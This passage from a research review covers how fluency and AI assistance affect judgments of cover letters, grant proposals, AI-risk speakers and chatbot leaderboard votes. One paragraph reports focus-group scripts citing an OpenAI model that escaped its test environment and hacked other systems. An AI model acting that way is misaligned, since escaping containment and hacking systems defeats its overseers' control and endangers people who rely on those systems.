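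Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated language often disguises weak research. But reviewers gave lower scores to the flagged papers with the most complex prose, which suggests that the disguise didn't work well on them. It might still work on people who only skim an abstract. Complexity and quality are also related in opposite ways in papers with and without AI help. For an editor who can't tell which papers are which, complexity therefore becomes less useful for deciding what to read closely as the share of AI-assisted papers grows.

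### Cover letters

Economists explain why such signs work with a theory that goes back to Michael Spence in 1973. Employers can learn something about ability from a signal if able people can produce it more easily than others can. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested whether written proposals for coding jobs on Freelancer.com had worked in this way. They had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18 on nine criteria. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the applicant had understood the task, and four were more generic, such as clear English and a professional tone.

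Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation better improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by about $26, on a site where most bids in the sample were between $30 and $250. Employers valued tailoring that showed the applicant had read the job description. When Galdin and Silbert scored the generic criteria separately, the value employers placed on them was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Clean, professional prose alone apparently didn't improve an applicant's chances, which is hard to reconcile with ease of reading having a large effect.

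In the data from after March 2024, the value of a better proposal had fallen to about $15. Proposals written with the site's own AI tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, and those that took workers longer scored lower. The score also stopped predicting how the work turned out. Before ChatGPT, each extra point was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance that the hired worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. Afterwards the estimate was almost zero, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point. The time a worker spent on the proposal still predicted success, but employers can't see it.

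Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the AI tool's arrival on the same site in April 2023, using 5.8 million bids from that year. The correlation between a tailored letter and an employer's reply fell by 52 percent. Workers who had written less tailored letters before gained the most from the tool, as in the example where false claims catch up with true ones. The correlation between replies and the worker's reputation score rose by 22 percent. A newcomer with a good letter but no record therefore found it harder to stand out.

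The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers could not see who had used it, so people who tailored their own letters probably benefited less from doing so. However, some of the letters written without the tool may have come from ChatGPT, which the data don't show.

How much harm this has done is less clear. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which proposals carry no information about ability, and found that employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Cui and colleagues found no overall change in hiring, wages or job completion in the months after the tool arrived. The simulation removes the signal completely, whereas the real market lost only part of it and employers could turn to reputation. Both studies use the same website, so they are not independent evidence about hiring elsewhere.

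AI help need not make applications less informative. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, model a pitch as a sum that the evaluator sees only as a total:

pitch quality = effort + expertise + boost from AI + noise

If the evaluator makes the best possible guess about expertise, the average squared error is

average error = (1 − ρ²) × variance of expertise

where ρ is the correlation between expertise and pitch quality. AI makes the guesses worse if it weakens this correlation, as when it helps weak candidates somewhat more than strong ones. If experts gain much more from it, the guesses improve. Because the formula squares ρ, they would also improve if weak candidates gained so much that the correlation became strongly negative. The evaluator could then treat an impressive pitch as a warning, like Unkelbach's participants who had learned to distrust ease.

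Cowgill and colleagues had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT. Employers and investors judged the writers' expertise 4 to 9 percent less accurately when the writers had access to it. Accuracy improved for writers from countries where English is not the main language, because experts gained more from the tool than non-experts did. Perhaps it helped those experts express knowledge that their English had hidden. If so, the better prose improved readers' understanding rather than biasing them.

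Evaluators can also ask for evidence that is harder to fake. Evaluators in the experiments wanted more background checks and market research when candidates had access to ChatGPT. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) uses a theoretical model to show that able applicants may still distinguish themselves by producing much better written work or doing a supervised work trial. But the extra work can outweigh the savings from AI, so everyone may be worse off even if employers still learn who is able.

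### Grant proposals

Researchers have less evidence on grants, because agencies usually keep rejected proposals confidential. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) examined all the proposals that two large American universities had sent to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for projects starting between 2021 and 2025. Qian, Wen and colleagues estimated AI use from the wording of the abstracts and compared proposals by the same investigators. At the NSF, AI use had no significant link with success. At the NIH, moving from low AI use (the 25th percentile) to high use (the 75th) was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher.

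*When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), an essay on research funding, predicts that polish will lose its value as a sign of competence once anyone can produce it, but that evaluators will keep rewarding it, so applicants will compete to write ever smoother proposals. This would fit the NIH result, but the essay has no data, and the result has other possible explanations. Qian and colleagues found that proposals with more AI use were closer in content to projects the same agency had recently funded. When they had a language model rewrite old abstracts without changing the science, the abstracts' similarity to funded projects hardly changed, so the ideas themselves seem to have become more conventional. NIH reviewers may have preferred safer projects rather than smoother prose.

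Whatever the cause, reviewers at neither agency appeared to penalize AI-assisted proposals. The NIH later announced, in July 2025, that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original work.

### Whether readers mark down AI-sounding text

AI prose has a style that readers could learn to recognise. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, compared models before and after post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. One detection program flagged 98.5 percent of the assistants' texts as AI-written, but only 9.2 percent of the raw models'. Some professional readers say they notice the style too. A hiring manager told LeadDev, a trade publication, that most cover letters he receives now have the same wording and structure, and that he rarely reads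 them unless the CV already stands out.

Experiments on readers' reactions often test the effect of learning that AI was involved, rather than the effect of the writing itself. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), some participants liked a text but thought less of it after learning that AI had helped write it. One said the text seemed to lack a soul. The text had not changed, so its style and how easy it was to read can't explain the drop.

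Even disclosing AI authorship has no reliable effect. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people a story of about 200 words and told them that a human had written it, that AI had written it, or nothing about the author. The label made no reliable difference to how creative or enjoyable they found the story. People who thought more effort had gone into it enjoyed it more, including when they believed AI had written it. A study of this size could easily miss a small penalty for the AI label, but it should have detected a large one.

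Researchers have to leave out the AI label to test whether the style itself puts readers off. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) did this in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about their political opinions, then edited AI-generated versions until these reflected their views. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing which were which. On 100-point scales, they rated the AI-assisted versions 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative. In a later study, other readers trusted the AI-assisted writers more.

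These readers did not penalise AI-sounding prose. The higher ratings reflect more than fluency, though. Some models received only a number showing how far the writer agreed with a proposition, so they supplied arguments the writer had never made. The AI-assisted writers also seemed better educated and richer, and the odds that readers took them for native English speakers were about four times as high. The AI had removed signs of the writers' background, so stereotypes may have contributed to the extra trust, along with easier reading and fuller content.

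The best evidence that readers are learning a new association comes from employers on Freelancer.com. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between tailored letters and replies fell within the first month, and fell further among employers who had recently hired for similar jobs. Within a month, few employers can have hired someone because of an AI-written letter and then been disappointed by the work. They more likely noticed that everyone's letters were suddenly well tailored, and inferred that tailoring was now a weaker sign of a good applicant. Unkelbach's participants, by contrast, learned from many examples with known answers.

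These employers came to give less weight to tailoring, which had been a sign of effort. They had never placed much value on clean English, so the change was narrower than a distrust of easy prose. *Labor market signals* (2026) describes two field experiments with cover letters, in which recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on good letters written by people. This also suggests that recruiters were looking for effort, not that they disliked smooth writing. To test for a reversal like Unkelbach's, an experimenter would have to vary how easy the same text is to read and check whether people who often read AI prose now believe the easier version less.

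## Expert credibility in debates about AI risk

No published experiment appears to have tested whether the accent, voice, recording quality or prose of someone arguing about AI risk affects what people believe when the argument is held fixed. Any conclusion about whether processing fluency matters in these debates is therefore an inference from studies of other things, such as which messages change people's minds about AI.

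### Messages and messengers

In the closest experiment, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave American readers seven or eight pages of explanatory articles about language models or about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. One version described the systems in human terms, for example as thinking and making decisions, while the other covered the same substance in neutral terms. Readers answered questions before and after, including whether humans might lose control of AI. When the researchers pooled the results for the two technologies, the data favoured no effect of the human-like wording on 12 of 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the last.

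Of the 815 people in the analysis, 97 read articles warning of catastrophe instead. Afterward, they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing, but it was unclear whether they had become more worried about losing control of AI. Hou and colleagues suggest that substance may matter more than style. However, they did not measure how easy the articles felt to read, and the human-like and neutral versions may have been equally easy. The result therefore applies only to human-like wording, and fluency could still have an effect.

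*Just the Facts* (2026) gives better evidence that smooth prose is not enough to persuade people. In the study, an AI tried to talk people out of a conspiracy belief under various instructions. Only the instruction to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument clearly weakened the effect. Telling the AI to be concise cut its replies from 1,226 words per conversation to 588, with no detectable loss of persuasion. The AI presumably wrote just as fluently without facts as with them, so fluency alone cannot explain most of its persuasiveness.

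The source of a message also seems to matter less than its content. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed Americans short texts that either praised AI's environmental benefits or warned about its energy use, and attributed them to a scientist or a news outlet. On a scale from −100 to 100, the warning lowered people's expectations by 28 points when it came from the scientist and by 30 when it came from the news outlet. The favourable text raised them by 20 and 21 points respectively. Of the many outcomes measured, the messenger made a detectable difference only to people's interest in AI-enabled fridges. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) similarly found that arguments about public policy persuaded readers about equally whether they were labelled as coming from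 a human expert or an AI. People read the messages in both experiments, so a speaker's voice could not have affected the results.

Citing famous people may make warnings about AI risk more convincing to some audiences. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which Americans reacted to scripts about AI risk. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and participants found catastrophic risks much more plausible. The script also changed in other ways, and Engagious gives no figures for the shift, so the comparison is only suggestive.

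Extinction is a hard subject to campaign on, whoever is speaking. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the weakest theme. Neuroscience News describes experiments by political scientists in Zurich in which more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain worried much more about present harms than about future catastrophe. These studies varied what people read about, so they cannot isolate the effect of delivery. But they show that comparing the popularity of real speakers would be misleading, since someone who talks about jobs has an easier subject than someone who talks about extinction.

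*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to testing the speakers who warn about AI risks. It showed 635 Chinese adults mock social media posts about AI risks attributed to six kinds of source, including scientists, governments and AI companies. The experiment again used written posts. Zhang has released the raw data and the design.

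At a Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk on why advanced AI could cause extinction, then discussed it with the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered theirs.

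The survey had no control group, one of the researchers gave the talk, and people who have just heard a talk may give the answer it favored. Even if the talk did cause the change, everyone heard the same speaker make the same case, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the delivery from that of the argument. The most useful finding here is that newcomers changed their views most, since they are the people most likely to be influenced by delivery if it affects belief about AI risk at all.

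### Debates and long disagreements

Audience votes at public debates can provide very little evidence about the effect of the speakers' delivery. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 67 percent of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand, and 92 percent said they were open to changing their minds. Munk Debates (2023) reports that only 3 percent changed their opinion, while the blog Global Nerdy reports a 4 percent gain for the opponents.

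Both figures are net changes, so many more people could have switched sides in each direction. Suppose one in ten people on each side had changed their mind. The motion would have lost 6.7 percent of the audience and gained 3.3 percent, for a net loss of 3.4 points, even though both teams had been equally persuasive, because the larger side had more people to lose. The vote also combines the effects of four speakers, their arguments and their reputations. If delivery helped one member of a team and hurt the other, the result would not show it.

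Some participants avoid in-person debates. When the blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI in 2026, Pinker preferred to exchange letters. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, agreed that in-person debates are bad for truth-seeking, and Pinker (2026) continued the argument in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* In letters, sound quality and accent can't affect credibility, but readers can still be swayed by how smoothly each man writes.

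In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict future events, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting events. According to the institute's summary, the participants spent eight weeks reading, holding online discussions and talking on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Over that time, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

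Even this small movement owed little to the discussion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so their disagreement probably did not come from misunderstanding. They differed on deeper questions, such as how fast the world usually changes and how much to trust a theoretical argument with many steps. The best question they found for the period to 2030 was whether evaluators would discover dangerous abilities in AI systems, and the answer was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups.

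Delivery is a poor explanation for this disagreement. The gap existed before the participants met, and they had weeks to get used to one another's speech and writing. Clearer expression would probably not have closed it either, since each side already understood the other. But the institute had chosen people who disagreed strongly, and they worked far harder than a radio audience would, so their stubbornness doesn't show how someone hearing the arguments for the first time would react. Such stubbornness is also not unique to debates about AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scientists who had worked on joint projects with their opponents, and about 34 percent reported that beliefs had shifted.

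### Why delivery might matter

The main reason to expect fluency to affect credibility here is that lay listeners have little else to judge by. They cannot test a claim about the year 2100, and deferring to experts does not help when the experts disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent, with LeCun, who puts it near zero. The survey also found that many machine learning specialists knew little about the core ideas of AI safety, so a listener may not know who counts as an expert. Past accuracy is also an uncertain guide. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters in an earlier tournament had given only a 9.7 percent probability to AI achievements that happened, and the domain experts had also underestimated progress.

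Many people are hearing the arguments about AI risk for the first time. *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported a surge of public fear in a single week of September 2026. Party loyalty also gives people less guidance on AI than on other subjects, because AI is not yet a strongly polarising issue in the United States, Germany or Italy, where Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people.

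In a broadcast debate, a guest on a poor connection may lose more credibility when alternating with a guest in the studio, because ease of processing affects judgments most when it contrasts with difficulty.

People who warn about AI use slogans such as the book title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and people who doubt them talk of "doomers" and "science fiction". Repetition may make these phrases seem truer, as it does with trivia, but listeners often hear a slogan from someone who is attacking it, which could cancel the effect. If both sides repeat their slogans about equally, neither gains an advantage.

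### Why it might matter little

In most laboratory studies, listeners judge a speaker they don't know. Much of the audience for the best-known people in the AI debate is already familiar with them, perhaps through their books, posts and past predictions. One recording with poor sound does little to change an opinion formed over years.

Listeners can also consider a speaker's position and interests. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) points out that when company heads call their own technology dangerous, they reinforce the idea that only a few firms can build it safely, which helps them raise funds. An AI company employee who doubts the danger also has an interest in being believed. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, one adult in five trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, while others named university researchers or international bodies.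 Listeners can also consider a speaker's political allies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, from opposite ends of American politics, both supported a declaration on AI policy.

Such information does not always cancel the effect of delivery, though. Poor sound lowered ratings of the Science Friday scientists despite their introductions, and a simpler translation raised ratings of Descartes among students who knew he was the author.

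Strong prior views are another obstacle. *UK Compass*, which draws on a survey of 2,774 British adults, describes the public as having already made up its mind about AI and largely wanting protection from it. Wiblin summarises Pew Research Center surveys in which the American public was far gloomier about AI than experts were, despite the industry's long effort to promote the benefits. This is compatible with the lack of partisan division, because firm opinions need not follow party lines. But many people who think AI companies need stricter rules may still be undecided about the risk of extinction.

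A fluency effect is also likely to weaken as people keep listening. They often hear arguments about AI risk in podcasts that last for hours, which is probably long enough to get used to an accent. It is less clear whether they adapt as well to a tinny microphone. A first impression could also matter if it makes people stop listening before they adapt.

Delivery is most likely to matter when a newcomer hears a short clip of an unknown speaker, and least likely when a follower hears a familiar one. Even for the newcomer, it probably changes the opinion of the speaker more than belief in the claim. Foreign accents had this effect when Italian listeners judged trivia, but the finding may not carry over to AI risk, where claims depend more on the speaker's authority.

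None of this favours either side of the debate. Poor audio should hurt the credibility of a speaker who warns of catastrophe about as much as that of one who doubts it. Anyone who attributes the other side's success to slick delivery needs to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to their own side.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would use a single transcript of a three-minute argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Speakers unknown to the public would record it, some with a native accent and some with a foreign one. The researchers would make a clean and a tinny copy of every recording, and introduce the speaker either as a professor of computer science or as an interested amateur. Each participant would hear one of the eight resulting versions, chosen at random.

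Participants would then rate how likely the catastrophe is and, separately, how competent and trustworthy the speaker seems. Earlier work shows why one rating cannot replace the other. In an exploratory part of *Voicing Uncertainty* (2024), people who heard spoken forecasts trusted some accents less on average, but their decisions did not vary with accent. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), language models passed texts about artificial sweeteners from one to another about a hundred times. Readers rated the resulting texts 0.5 to 1 point more credible on a seven-point scale, without a matching change in what they intended to do.

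The researchers would also need to give listeners a short comprehension quiz and ask how much effort the listening took. If tinny sound lowered belief only among people who missed part of the argument, the cause would be poorer understanding. If it lowered belief among people who understood everything but found the listening hard, the likely cause would be how hard the listening felt. If an accent still lowered belief when the speech was clear and easy to follow, that would suggest a stereotype. If a credential in the introduction protects a speaker, bad sound should lower belief in the professor less than belief in the amateur.

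How many people would this take? The difference between two group averages, in standard deviations, has a standard error of √(2/n), where n is the number of people in each group. To detect a true difference d with 80 percent power, meaning in four experiments out of five, d must be about 2.8 standard errors. This is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5 percent significance test, and 0.84, for the power. Solving for n gives

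n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 390 people per group (2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392). An effect of 0.35, the size of the original microphone effect on hiring, takes 128 per group, and an effect of 0.1 takes 1,568.

The smallest of these effects may be the realistic one for belief. If a tinny microphone lowered the speaker's rating by 0.35 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of that rating changed belief by 0.3 standard deviations, belief would fall by only about 0.1 standard deviations.

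With 392 people for each of the eight versions, the experiment would need 3,136 participants. Half (1,568) would hear clean sound and half tinny sound, which is just enough to detect an average effect of 0.1. The same sample could detect a difference of 0.2 between the penalties for professors and amateurs. A study of this size is feasible. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) set a quota of 1,800 people in each of two countries, about 450 per condition.

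Accent is harder to test than sound quality because the two accents need different speakers. If individual voices vary in appeal by 0.2 standard deviations, ten voices per accent leave a standard error of about 0.09 that adding listeners cannot reduce. The experiment would then detect a true accent effect of 0.2 standard deviations only about 60 percent of the time. Using forty voices per accent would halve that error.

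The researchers should repeat the study with a second transcript, of equal length and difficulty, which argues that the danger of AI is exaggerated. With another 3,136 people, they could detect whether bad sound lowers one side's credibility more than the other's, if the difference is at least 0.14 standard deviations.

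## How length, formatting and tone shift human votes on AI answers

Nobody has run that experiment on speakers, but there is plenty of data on AI answers. Arena and similar sites have collected hundreds of thousands of blind votes, and longer and more heavily formatted answers tend to win them, though the reason is much less clear.

### How Arena collects votes

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, began as a doctoral research project at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Arena's *How It Works*, visitors write their own prompts and choose which of two anonymous answers they prefer. People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so many voters cannot easily tell which answer has its facts right.

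LMArena (2025), which released 140,000 of these votes, explains that a visitor can continue the conversation after voting. Two new models then respond, and both receive the winning answer as context. About 70 percent of votes come from the first round. In later rounds, the models continue from an answer that may have won partly because of its style.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena discards votes on prompts meant to make a model reveal its identity, limits votes on very common prompts and removes voters whose choices look arbitrary. These filters reduce noise, but they cannot remove a preference for long answers when careful voters share it.

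### Adding style to the formula

In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to explain why a small model, GPT-4o mini, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. They added style to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ·z)

Here r_A and r_B are the strengths of the two models, and σ(x) is the logistic function from the original formula, 1 / (1 + e^−x). The style difference z is how far answer A exceeds answer B in some feature, such as length, and the weight γ is how much that feature counts in the votes. With several features, the formula has a product γz for each.

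Li and colleagues measured length in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. They also counted headings, passages in bold and lists. For each feature they calculated

z = (feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

and then rescaled the result so that 1 means one standard deviation. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Before rescaling, an answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 scores about 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 scores 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times.

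A logistic regression then finds the strengths and weights that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose models A and B are compared on many prompts, and A's answer is longer on some and shorter on others. If A wins more often when its answer is longer, the weight on length is positive. The original version of LMSYS's *Does style matter?* gives the following weights.

| Feature | All four features | Formatting only | Length only |
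|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | not included | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | not included |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | not included |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | not included |

Suppose two models are equally strong, but A's answer has a style advantage of 0.25. A's chance of winning rises from 50 percent to σ(0.25), or about 56 percent. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival has this advantage, because the weight on length is almost exactly 0.25. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text, and no other style difference, would have only about a 50.5 percent chance of winning.

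An advantage of 0.25 can also offset a weaker model's disadvantage. If model A would win 44 percent of votes against model B when their styles match, the extra length raises A's share to about 50 percent. On the usual rating scale, where a 400-point lead means tenfold odds of winning, 0.25 equals about 43 points.

The weight on lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the formula includes length. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so without length in the formula, the weight on lists also reflects the effect of length. Omitting any other feature could distort the weights in the same way.

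### Which models moved

The next table gives the ranks of some well-known models in 2024, before and after LMSYS adjusted for style. Several models can share a rank.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

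After the adjustment, the two small models fell and two Claude models rose, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet tying for first place on difficult prompts. Li and colleagues also list Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but its overall rank did not change, and it rose only from fourth to third on difficult prompts.

Length has by far the largest weight, but adjusting for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus further than adjusting for length alone. How far a model moves depends on both the weight and how unusual the model's style is. Claude 3 Opus probably used much less formatting than other models, so even the small weight on formatting made a noticeable difference.

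### Tone and emojis

Arena extended the method in 2025 to count emojis and classify tone. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted each model's side of the conversation into one of five categories, from very negative to very positive. Arena told it to judge the wording and ignore whether the subject was cheerful. After the adjustment, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.7 rose.

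Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent. These win rates are not adjusted for which models wrote the answers. If the strongest models of early 2025 also wrote the most cheerful answers, voters would appear to favor cheerfulness even where they preferred those answers for other reasons.

Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, by 54 percent to 46. Arena suggests that this comes from prompts such as "Roast me", where the user asks to be insulted. The tone is part of the content there, so a polite refusal would be a worse answer.

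### Waiting time on SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) ranks AI models using comparisons that users make during ordinary conversations. Scale, a company that supplies data for training AI, runs a chat application where users talk to a model of their choice. The application occasionally offers them a second answer, from a randomly selected model, beside their current model's answer, and hides both models' names until they vote. Most participants vote only a few times, and nearly 89 percent have been to college.

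Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20 percent of comparisons, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67 percent, with ties counted separately. Google's Gemini models wrote the longest answers and also ranked high, so some of this gap may come from other differences between the models rather than from length. When Scale adjusted for length alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

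Scale also counted formatting elements and recorded how long each answer took to load. Users preferred better-formatted answers and slower ones. Adjusting for loading time alone moved a version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering from second place to seventh. Scale suggests that users take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, though a model may also take longer on a prompt because it is working out a better answer. By contrast, *compar:IA* (2026), a description of a French voting site, suggests that fast answers may seem more fluent or reliable.

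Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, did not consistently return formatted text when Scale requested answers through their programming interface. Adjusting for formatting moved o3 from ninth to fifth, so its low unadjusted rank partly reflected how its answers looked in one application. Other software might have displayed them differently.

### The French votes

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, examined a wider range of features in 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. For each vote, they reconstructed the text the voter could see at that moment and measured its length, formatting, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary, defined as the share of different words within a moving window.

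With the other features held constant, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 11.0 percent higher odds of winning. The increase was 16.8 percent for more varied vocabulary and 8.3 percent for length. Between equal models, these odds correspond to win rates of about 52.6, 53.9 and 52.0 percent, so each association is small. Arena's weight on length, which looks larger, can't be compared with the 8.3 percent figure because Li and colleagues used relative differences in length and Zilinskas and colleagues used absolute ones.

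Length mattered much more among short answers. When Zilinskas and colleagues split the votes at the median length, each additional standard deviation of length was associated with 44.6 percent higher odds among shorter answers, but only 6.3 percent among longer ones. This pattern fits voters who wanted enough information better than voters who simply liked long texts, because an answer that is already complete gains little from another paragraph.

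Adjusting for all features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Models with heavy formatting fell, and several that were more concise rose.

### How leaderboards use style control now

Arena publishes its rankings for text, images as input, search and documents both with and without style control. It publishes only one version of its rankings for web development and for generated images and video. The changelog implies that the version with style control is normally the default, since an August 2025 entry announces an exception for search. Arena made the version without style control the default there because it had noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently. LMArena has published the code for both kinds of ranking as *Arena-Rank*.

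Arena also adjusts for influences other than style in the same way. In March 2026, it began turning a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. In these votes, the model on the left had an advantage, and so did a model from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena has added a term to the formula for each advantage. The same-company advantage could be a fluency effect, if readers find a familiar style easier to follow, but a model may also write better when it continues text like its own.

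Compar:IA applies style control by default. Zilinskas and colleagues report that, on 27 July 2026, this adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

Many people would find the adjusted order more believable because they already expect GPT-5.3 to be the better model, so Zilinskas and colleagues compared the French rankings with benchmarks that do not depend on votes. The broadest benchmark covered 38 of the models. Its rank correlation was 0.717 with the unadjusted ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after adjusting for everything. If the adjustment removed only bias, one would expect the correlation to rise. Adjusting for formatting lowered it slightly on all seven benchmarks, though each difference could be due to chance. Neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium was among the 38 models, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether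 their large changes in rank were corrections.

### Why the weights are not effects

The weight on length measures how much more often longer answers win, not how much an answer would gain from being made longer. Suppose voters care only about whether an answer is correct. Long answers, which set out their reasoning, are correct 70 percent of the time, and short ones 50 percent. When only one of the two answers is correct, voters choose it, and otherwise they toss a coin. The long answer is the only correct one in 35 percent of comparisons (0.7 × 0.5), and the short one in 15 percent (0.3 × 0.5). Coin tosses split the other 50 percent evenly, so the long answer wins 60 percent of the votes even though voters ignore length.

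A regression on these votes gives length a weight of about 0.41, the natural logarithm of 60/40. This is larger than Arena's real estimate, although no voter in the example cares about length. Style control would then remove credit for the reasoning that made models right. Suppose instead that voters ignore correctness and pick the longer answer 60 percent of the time. The weight is again 0.41, but now it would be right to remove it. The lengths and winners look the same in both cases, so more votes of the same kind would not distinguish them.

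Li and colleagues accept this limitation and give a similar example, in which a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better. In 2024 they hoped to run randomised trials, and two years later Zilinskas and colleagues were still recommending that arenas do so.

Style still helps predict votes when the competing models are evenly matched. Liu (2026) reanalysed about 98,000 of the released Arena votes with a model that used 11 features of style and no information about meaning. Given a random winning answer and a random losing one, the model ranked the winner higher 65.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the competing models had nearly the same overall win rate, the figure fell to 58.5 percent, but predictions based on which models were competing reached only 53 percent.

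The 58.5 percent figure is weak evidence for Liu's conclusion that formatting decides votes between equally strong models. It is not far above guessing, and two models with the same record can still give answers of different quality to a particular prompt. In the example above, each model could write the longer and better answer half the time, and length would still predict the winner.

### Experiments on confidence and length

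Researchers have to vary style themselves to find out whether it changes judgments. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied assertiveness and complexity by giving language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively, and in simple or complex language. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the answers, and another looked for errors. Hosking and colleagues also checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves.

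The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, partly because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The cautious answers were therefore more accurate, but their uncertain tone made them seem less so. The researchers knew the study's purpose when they checked the answers, so their judgments may have been biased. The models were also far weaker than current ones, so the error rates are out of date, but there is no obvious reason readers would have become less sensitive to tone.

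Assertiveness also correlated strongly with overall quality ratings, at 0.68. This figure has the same weakness as the Arena votes, because good answers may sound more assertive. An earlier part of the study suggests why tone could affect ratings. Refusals, which any reader can see, lowered quality ratings the most, while factual errors, which take some work to find, had only a small influence.

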